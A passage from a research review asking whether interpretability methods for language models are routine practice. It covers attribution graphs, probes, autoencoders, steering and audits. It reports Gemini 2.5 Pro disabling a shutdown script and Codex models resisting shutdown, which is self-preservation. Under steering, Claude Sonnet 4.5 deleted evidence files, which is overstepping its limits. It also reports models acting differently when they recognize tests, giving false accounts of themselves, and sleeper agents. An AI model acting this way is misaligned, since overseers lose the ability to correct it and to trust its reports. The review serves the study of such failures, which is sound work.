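2. They run the original model on one prompt, record its attention patterns and hold them fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add an error term to make up the difference. On this prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model.
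3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. With attention fixed, this is the feature's activation times the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2. The result is an attribution graph, with a point for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and an arrow for each contribution.
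4. They remove the points and arrows that matter least to the output. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the points and one in 500 arrows are left.
5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features that seem to have similar meanings.
6. They strengthen or weaken the groups in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its answer to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

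An attribution graph looks much like gprof's call graph, but the functions in a call graph already have names, so gprof needs no equivalent of the fifth step.

The match in the second step is exact only because the error terms guarantee it. Without them, the largest substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Even with them, the substitute may reach the same output in a different way, so the sixth step is essential. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that.

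### How much human time it takes

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says each prompt takes a person a few hours, even when it is only tens of words long. If "a few" means three and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation takes about 12 hours. Newcomers would probably need longer than these researchers, who invented the method.

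Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct date. In another case, someone had disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Nearly all the points in the graph for those tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

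A larger dictionary reduces the errors but can make the graph harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A person then has to recognize that several features have roughly the same function and group them by hand.

Extra computing can save human time in other ways. A cross-layer transcoder has many more weights than a set of separate transcoders with the same number of features. But in a comparison on the 18-layer model, its average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders, which leaves a person fewer steps to interpret.

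### Answers of many tokens

An attribution graph explains only one token, and most answers have many. Explaining every token of a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs, or about 1,500 hours at three hours each, and somebody would still have to connect the graphs. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize many other mechanistic studies of language models for the same focus on single tokens.

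Researchers can avoid most of this work if they know which token to study. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. When asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote the line and then began the extra verse with "And now". Lindsey's team made a graph for "And" and found that features related to the biases were active. When they suppressed these features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

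Anyone could see where the extra verse started. If a model instead pursued a goal through thousands of tokens of ordinary-looking work, there might be no single word that stands out. Fixed attention would also be a bigger limitation in that case, because attention is how earlier tokens affect later ones.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that researchers developed most circuit-finding methods on sets of similar prompts, such as sentences that all test the same point of grammar. Newer methods can find a circuit for one user's question, or follow interactions between token positions. They also report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that parts of the model outside it may handle unusual cases. An engineer investigating unusual behaviour may therefore find that the explanation lies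 outside the circuit.

### What software can do instead of people

Software can already search for circuits. An older method, ACDC, tests the connections between a model's parts one at a time, by replacing what passes along each connection and running the model again. If there are 30,000 connections to test, it needs about 30,000 runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one backward pass:

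effect of a connection ≈ gradient × (value on the normal prompt − value on an altered prompt)

If the gradient is 0.5 and the two values are 3 and 1, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. One backward pass gives the gradient for every connection, as in training. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change in proportion to the value, so Barez and colleagues treat the method as an approximation.

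A list of important connections is still not an explanation. Orgad and colleagues complain that a developer looking for a bug needs more specific information than that two layers interact. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, still called circuit discovery "labor-intensive".

Labelling is the next step to automate, because large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand. At one minute per label, 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Language models therefore write many of the labels.

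The measured error rate of these labels depends on the test. One test, used in the neuron study that Cammarata co-wrote, is to predict a part's activations from its label. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour better with an explanation than without it. If people were right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation would improve their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing machine-written labels with labels from several people, but they describe such studies as slow, expensive and subjective, and say the field has no standard way to evaluate its methods. Accuracy figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

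Checking 400 random labels would be enough to estimate the overall share of correct ones to within about five percentage points, but it would not show which labels in a particular graph are wrong. One pruned graph in Ameisen and colleagues' paper has 55 points. If 90% of labels were right and the errors were independent, a graph with 55 labels would have a 0.3% chance of containing no mistakes.

A second language model could check the first one's labels, but the two might make the same mistakes. For instance, a checker given only the texts that activate the "John" neuron in Llama would probably have accepted the description that left out the neuron's effect on the output.

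In Lindsey and colleagues' study, people labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. This order matters because it is easy to find a label that fits a result one has already seen. Software could run the same experiments if someone first wrote down what each label predicts.

### Getting at the activations

All of these methods need access to a model's activations, but the software companies use to serve models is built to generate text quickly, and it normally discards activations as soon as it has used them. Some fast methods never produce certain values in full. For example, Flash Attention, a widely used technique, avoids writing out the complete table of how strongly each token attends to every other. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that table would have 100 million entries for each attention head (one of the model's units for computing attention), and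 a large model has many heads. Researchers who want to read the table have to switch to a slower method, as *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains.

Large models also run on many chips, so the activations a researcher wants may be on different machines. Ameisen and colleagues note that collecting activations from every layer takes no more computation than collecting them from one, but it multiplies the data sent over the network by the number of layers, or 64 times as much for the 64-layer model. They advise teams that train cross-layer transcoders to spend more time profiling and optimizing network operations.

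Another problem is that the same parts have different names in different models. In the Hugging Face library, through which most open models are available, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama at `model.model.layers`, so code written for one fails on the other. Updates to the library can cause worse problems. Dumas describes one after which the layers of Llama and Qwen returned their activations directly, instead of inside a bundle of several items. This caused silent bugs in many experiments. For example, code that took the first item in the bundle could now get the activations for only the first text.

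Three libraries deal with different parts of this problem:

| Library | How it works | What it solves | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Rewrites each model in a common form | The same names and commands work for every supported model | Someone has to add each new design by hand, and results may differ slightly from the original |
| NNsight | Reads and changes activations in the original Hugging Face model | The model behaves exactly as released | Names still differ between models, and updates can break code |
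| nnterp | Adds common names and automatic tests to NNsight | The same code runs on more than 50 models without rewriting them | The tests catch common faults but can't prove that the code is correct |

When a user loads a model, nnterp checks, among other things, that the activations have the expected dimensions and that changing them changes the output. Dumas, who wrote the library, reports that these tests caught the problem with the bundles on the day of the update. Like DWARF, nnterp provides a shared convention, but it depends on software that other people maintain. Dumas warns that a new Hugging Face release may break nnterp's access to attention patterns.

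Anthropic (2025) has also released a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, along with a website where users can explore them. Others can now use the method, but they still have to interpret the graphs themselves.

None of this helps with a model whose weights are secret. Customers of a closed model can send it text and read its replies, but they can't see its activations. Orgad and colleagues find this awkward because worries about the most powerful models often motivate interpretability research, and companies often keep those models closed. Only the companies, and anyone they give access to, could make the methods routine for these models.

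### Methods whose cost barely grows with size

The objection about scale is strongest for complete dictionaries and detailed explanations. A simple probe needs only one weight for each activation it reads. To train one on a single layer of the 64-layer model, a team could use one token from each of 10,000 labelled texts and store about 100 megabytes of activations, or 200 megabytes if the model were twice as wide.

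The logit lens also needs little computing, and it requires no training. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token, to the activations of an earlier layer. This shows researchers at which layer the eventual answer begins to rank highly. However, Barez and colleagues warn that earlier layers may hold information in a form that the final step can't decode properly. The words the method produces may also play no part in the model's calculation.

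Circuits made of neurons do not require a dictionary. Arora and colleagues found small circuits in Llama without training a transcoder or storing a large collection of activations. Although Ameisen and colleagues built the more resource-intensive tool, they expect that attribution graphs made from neurons would also provide plenty of insight. With neurons, repeating the work for a new model mostly means writing new labels.

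Larger models might even be easier to interpret if their neurons cover narrower concepts, as Cammarata found in image models. A narrow neuron is easier to label correctly, but there are more of them to label, and a person may have to examine several where one broad neuron would have been enough.

It isn't clear that the same happens in language models. Anthropic compared the features active when models processed the same sentences in different languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A feature for "small" that works in English, French and Chinese is more general than three separate ones, and a person has to label it only once. However, these were transcoder features, not neurons, and the "during" experiment shows that how specific features are depends partly on dictionary size.

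Anthropic's estimate of a few hours per prompt doesn't show whether the time rises with model size, because the prompts differed in difficulty and the main case studies used one model. Researchers could measure this by timing people as they explain how the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, for which comparable tools already exist, respond to the same prompts.

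## Whether interpretability outperforms simpler methods

Engineers may not use an interpretability method, even one they have the resources to run, if something simpler works as well. Stephen Casper's *EIS II* (2023) illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes five types of evidence for her explanation. When another researcher edits the network as her explanation suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, notices that few show black people, and suggests adding more that do and retraining. This mostly fixes the problem.

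Casper made up both researchers, so the parable can't show how often Bob's approach would work better. A reader commented that Google's actual solution, still in place in 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla.

### The argument from cheaper methods

Casper wants engineers to judge every method by the same standard, whether or not anyone calls it interpretability. The argument against interpretability runs as follows:

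1. Engineers adopt a new method only if it does something better than the methods they already have.
2. People who want to change or check a language model can already prompt it, fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or read the reasoning it writes before an answer. These methods are cheaper than studying its activations.
3. So interpretability will become routine only if it beats them at some useful task.

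A method should also count as better if it answers a question that earlier methods could not. For example, gprof improved on prof by showing which functions were making the calls. People also adopt methods without good evidence, as they did with feature attribution, whose charts many data scientists misread. The claim that interpretability takes more resources than simpler methods is true of circuit tracing, which takes hours per prompt, but a simple probe usually takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. The conclusion is still reasonable, and researchers have tested it on several tasks.

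### Steering a model towards a concept

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. In the two-neuron network from the discussion of superposition, a text about chess produces activations (1, 0). Adding the tax direction, (−0.5, −0.87), gives (0.5, −0.87). This raises the tax reading from −0.5 to 0.5 but lowers the chess reading from 1 to 0.5. Adding the direction twice raises the tax reading to 1.5 and lowers the chess reading to 0, so a user who asked about chess might get an answer about tax.

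Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared 12 ways of steering Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. They took 500 concepts from a list of labelled autoencoder features and tried to make the model work each concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

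score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so an answer that gets 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any one makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat one phrase. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose how strongly to steer and the other half to measure the result.

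They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to find the concept, or tells Gemma to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
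| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder with examples | Uses the feature that best separates labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
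| Probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as autoencoders on steering. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' score barely changed. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that activation steering catches up with prompting as models grow. The best activation-based method was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented themselves.

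Interpretability did much better at detecting concepts in text. Difference in means and a simple probe did slightly better than asking a language model. But the test may have been easy, because counting words worked nearly as well. A language model had written the texts that contained the concepts, and its writing habits may have made those texts easier to identify.

Poor feature labels were part of the autoencoders' problem. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve their steering. A direction that detects a concept may do little to steer the model toward it. The probe is the clearest example, scoring 0.940 for detection and 0.098 for steering.

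Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to test autoencoders more fairly in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and used them to steer the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. On several forums, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though prompting still scored higher.

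This partly reverses the earlier result, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven. LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Prompting did better with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Keeping only the best matches shows that some features steer well, but this does little to help an engineer whose concept has no good match. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. They call steering with features "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product, and see more use for it in research, to check whether a feature's label is right.

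### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what it would normally refuse). They expected autoencoders to do well on this task. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They thought a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features would be more likely to learn what makes a request harmful, and so do better on unfamiliar data.

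They trained the probes on 4,046 requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested them on 3,850 requests from different datasets, with new jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The linear probe scored an almost perfect 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on the same scale as the detection scores above. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the copy was missing some of the useful information.

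The linear probe scored 0.999, so autoencoders could at best have tied it. Smith and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one task, and consider other groups' similar results at least as important as their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) reports that autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simpler methods brought no consistent gain.

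Autoencoders helped Smith's team find a fault in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the fault before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could reveal similar faults.

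Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later added to the doubts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from artificial ones, but the researchers needed artificial data to know which features were present.

The linear probe that outperformed autoencoders in these results also works on activations, so it is an interpretability method too. Smith and colleagues expect that such probes can monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Their comparison doesn't show whether a probe outperforms a language model that only reads the request.

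### Google DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts from a "proxy task", something measurable in today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. Researchers first try the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

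The team's own work on autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders copy activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how accurate a useful copy had to be. It learned more from trying to use autoencoders on particular tasks. The team still thinks autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that respond to people or places the model knows facts about. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer or claim not to know one. When researchers already have a concept in mind, the team recommends building a dataset instead.

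Its example of the rule is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment and had to run a command to get each new one. A message told it that running the command again would shut it down before it had finished all the problems. The environment contained the shutdown script, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down".

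Gemini sometimes kept working on problems instead of allowing itself to be shut down, which looked like self-preservation. Studying the activations of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team first read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, and the team investigated no further.

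The change to the prompt matters as much as the reading because it tested the explanation. Without it, the team would have had to trust the model's account of its own behaviour. The same change doesn't always work. In a follow-up by the research group Palisade, which the team mentions, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. Google DeepMind could not investigate further because those models' weights are secret.

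The rule allows work on activations. The team praises Anthropic's use of steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a direction made from a single pair of prompts did as well as autoencoders. It also warns that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it," and that every extra step in a method adds settings, code and places for bugs.

### Why researchers are seldom asked to beat a simple method

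Orgad and colleagues also think researchers should compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with one another. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made, which is also the test for a named decision in this report's definition of routine practice.

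They rate research on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, meaning how well evidence supports that action. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" is low on both. One that specifies an exact change to a model's weights without reporting a test of it is high only on concreteness. Some work on correcting facts in a model by editing its weights is high on both, because researchers made the edits and measured the effects.

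Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of such work. Interpretability researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve the score on an established benchmark. Interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, so researchers can more easily avoid finding out that their method performs worse than a simpler one.

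They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share may be higher in the field as a whole, because people submitting to that workshop had good reason to emphasize practical uses. But the figure may also overstate the problem, because a single reviewer's complaint was enough for a paper to count.

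Some of Orgad and colleagues' successful examples combine Bob's approach with Alice's. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour, which helps engineers decide which examples to remove. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics study that identified harmful examples this way and matched or exceeded the best previous results with 33% of the original data.

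### Research without a practical goal

A comparison with prompting can only measure what a method does now, and basic science may prove useful later, in unexpected ways. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still aims to understand fully how networks work. He reports progress towards simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness, and argues that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model.

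Automatic differentiation supports this view. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors in 1970, and a test on a machine-learning task would have revealed little of his method's value. An example from interpretability is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Orgad and colleagues write that this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, because earlier designs of its type lacked this mechanism.

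Both cases are successes, though, and nobody has counted the undirected projects that produced nothing useful. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should do basic science, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that can test the findings.

That limit might have ended a project that the same document praises. A team supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chat model plays. The team found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character, which led to the testable question of whether steering along it makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's group can reasonably explore for longer because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

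A reader of Casper's post compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every way but improved because people judged them leniently. This is a good reason to fund research into tools that currently perform worse than prompting, but it gives engineers no reason to use those tools before they improve.

### When a score replaces understanding

Judging interpretability by its score on a task may also change what researchers study. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh argues that understanding a model and improving a score are separate goals, and that a field that tries to measure both will end up measuring only the score. Researchers who study activations have to do extra work while competing with people who can use any method that raises the score. The projects that survive will be those that score highest, whether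 or not anyone learned from them.

Suppose a team can take on only one of two projects. The first would raise a probe's detection score from 0.94 to 0.95, and the second would try to explain why probes that detect concepts well are bad at steering. A manager who looks only at scores will choose the first project, although the second might lead to better methods for both detection and steering.

A high score can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector might get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

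Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding. For example, if researchers claim that a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, they can predict that removing this direction will make the model answer harmful requests, then remove it and check. Such tests don't fully answer yogesh's objection, because someone still has to fund explanations that pass the test but have no immediate use.

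### When a model's own account may be false

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is honest and reasonably complete. Suppose two models give the same answers in every test, one because it is reliable and the other because it recognizes tests. Comparing those answers cannot distinguish the models, and asking them might not either. If their activations differ, an interpretability method could in principle detect the difference when every simpler method fails.

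*Pando* (2026) tests this idea on models that researchers had given known behaviours. Some of the models explained their behaviour truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. Prompting and each interpretability method used the same record of questions and answers, so no interpretability method could do better just by asking better questions. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or beat every method that used the models' internals. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients predicted the models' behaviour better than prompting did. Most of the other methods that used internals did not help.

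Interpretability can outperform simpler methods where its supporters would expect it to, at least on models built for the purpose. Simpler methods can also work well there. According to Google DeepMind, one of the best ways to draw out knowledge that a model is hiding has been to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue.

*Pando* studied models whose truthfulness was already known, but an engineer with a new model doesn't know whether it is telling the truth. An internal check is therefore worth considering even if it usually agrees with what the model says, because the engineer can investigate the cases where they disagree. The check's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong, since false alarms can easily outnumber real cases if models rarely give false accounts.

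## Interpretability in audits and monitoring

Before releasing a model, AI companies may audit it by examining its activations for faults that ordinary tests could miss. Once people are using the model, an automatic monitor can check its activations for signs of misuse during each conversation. Much of this work relies on linear probes and steering, which both start from a direction in the activations.

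### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a list of activations, x₁ to xₙ, into a score z and then into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the numbers w₁ to wₙ and b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

The earlier two-neuron network had a probe for texts about tax. Suppose the probe's training ends with w₁ = −4, w₂ = −7 and b = −2. A text about tax alone has activations (−0.5, −0.87), so z is 6.09 and p is 0.998. For a text about chess, with activations (1, 0), p is 0.002. For a text about both, p is 0.89.

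During training, the loss is −ln p for a text labelled "tax" and −ln(1 − p) for any other. The text about both topics adds 0.12 to the loss, but would add 2.3 if the probe gave it a probability of 0.1. The computer adjusts the w's and b to lower the total loss, as in training any network. The team then picks the probability above which the probe reports "tax", preferably using texts that were not in the training set.

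The method is about ten years old. Barez and colleagues trace its popularity to studies from 2015 to 2018, in which researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as grammatical category or sentence length.

### How to compute a steering direction

To find a direction for steering, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other:

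direction = activations with the property − activations without it

Subtracting a model's activations after one prompt from its activations after another largely cancels out whatever the two prompts have in common. Suppose a two-neuron model has activations (3, 1) after a prompt that describes a test and (1, 2) after one that describes a real conversation. The direction for "this is a test" is then (2, −1). To suppress it at half strength, researchers subtract (1, −0.5) from the activations at every token, so (2.5, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5). With a single pair of prompts, the direction may also reflect accidental differences, such as sentence length. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem.

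Researchers can also build a probe from contrasting prompts. Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Each prompt contained a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and no information about the trigger. The resulting probes scored above 0.99 at predicting when the model would misbehave, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might be harder to catch.

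### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes this as the first such audit of a leading language model, to the company's knowledge.

Anthropic's behavioural tests became harder to interpret as training went on, because the model remarked more and more often that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful when it made such a remark. Discarding the runs with these remarks might not have solved the problem, since the model could also recognize a test without mentioning it.

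They first looked for what had changed inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a partly trained version, then compared how active its features were in that version and in the final model. On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the features whose activity had increased most respond to fake or fictional content. Feature activity on ordinary documents had hardly changed.

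The researchers then tried suppressing 14 directions that seemed related to recognizing a test. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They ran the model on 100 invented situations where it could do something wrong. In one, the model worked for a company whose techniques it had been sharing with students, and it could delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused. When the researchers suppressed a direction for being in a test, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

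| Model | Change to activations | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random autoencoder features | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Test-related directions suppressed | 0–5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | About 11% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. The random features were a control for the possibility that a strong enough disturbance would make any model behave badly. They produced no misaligned actions, so the increase in such actions probably had something to do with what the test-related directions represent.

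### What the 8% figure means

The audit is good evidence that the original 0% was partly a product of the test, but it doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. The 8% is the highest result from 14 steering directions, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get a visible effect without garbling the output. Even for one direction chosen in advance, 8 cases out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

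Steering had smaller effects in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final one, which suggests that training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognizing tests.

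Steering may also have changed more than the model's awareness of being in a test. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions combine this awareness with ethical behaviour, though nothing in the prompts or the feature labels suggests it. When the model misbehaves, it usually reasons aloud about whether to do so. It didn't do this when it deleted the files, so the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning. The control with random features makes this less likely, but the researchers matched the control's strength only to the other autoencoder features, not to the directions from contrasting prompts.

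The audit found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. When steering made it behave worse, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

Behavioural tests alone had raised the suspicion. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. The steering experiment added a rough measure of how much this awareness mattered. Anthropic suggests repeating the experiment as it makes its tests more realistic. If suppressing the awareness then made less difference, that would suggest the tests had improved.

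### Internal analysis in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic has continued to analyse its models this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, has a section on "white-box" analyses, meaning ones that look inside the model. It covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training, and a study of overly aggressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, describes three tools:

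- Sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as one about rationalizing theft.
- Directions for emotions, which the researchers computed by contrasting activations on stories about characters with different feelings. Strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and strengthening negative ones made them rarer. Few people would have guessed this from the labels.
- An "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in words. It may make things up, so the analysts trust a concept only if it appears consistently at many tokens.

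*Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an AI wiki, quotes the model's card as reporting that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Any errors in the tools used to produce this figure would also affect its accuracy.

The wiki page also describes a 24-hour review before Anthropic let its staff use the model in tools where it acts on its own, such as a coding assistant. A team that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 quick checks. A bad result could presumably have kept the model out of these tools, so the review comes close to a named decision. But the examples on the page are mainly tests of behaviour, such as replaying a week of real coding requests. None shows that a finding from the activations changed the outcome.

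Anthropic used white-box probing again for Claude Opus 4.7. Another of its system cards lists a further experiment that suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and the use of feature activations to investigate deception by omission. This repetition suggests that internal analysis has become a standard part of Anthropic's own audits, which would meet the condition that a method run by default.

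The audits meet the other conditions for routine practice less well. Anthropic's staff audit Anthropic's own models, often with methods the company helped develop, so the audits are weak evidence that other people can get sound results. It is also unclear whether any release has depended on them. Anthropic chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and its description of the steering experiments doesn't include a rate of misaligned actions that would have delayed the release.

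A single audit can't establish an error rate. Researchers could estimate one by planting faults in some of the models in a test set, as they did to test heat maps, and counting how many of those faults the auditors find and how often they report a fault that isn't there.

### Google's probes for Gemini

A monitor makes the same judgement about millions of conversations, so its errors are easier to count. It must also be cheap to run. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but this could double the cost if that model were as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations that the first model has already computed.

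Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to try simple methods first, and has developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The simplest was a linear probe that scored each token and averaged the scores over the prompt.

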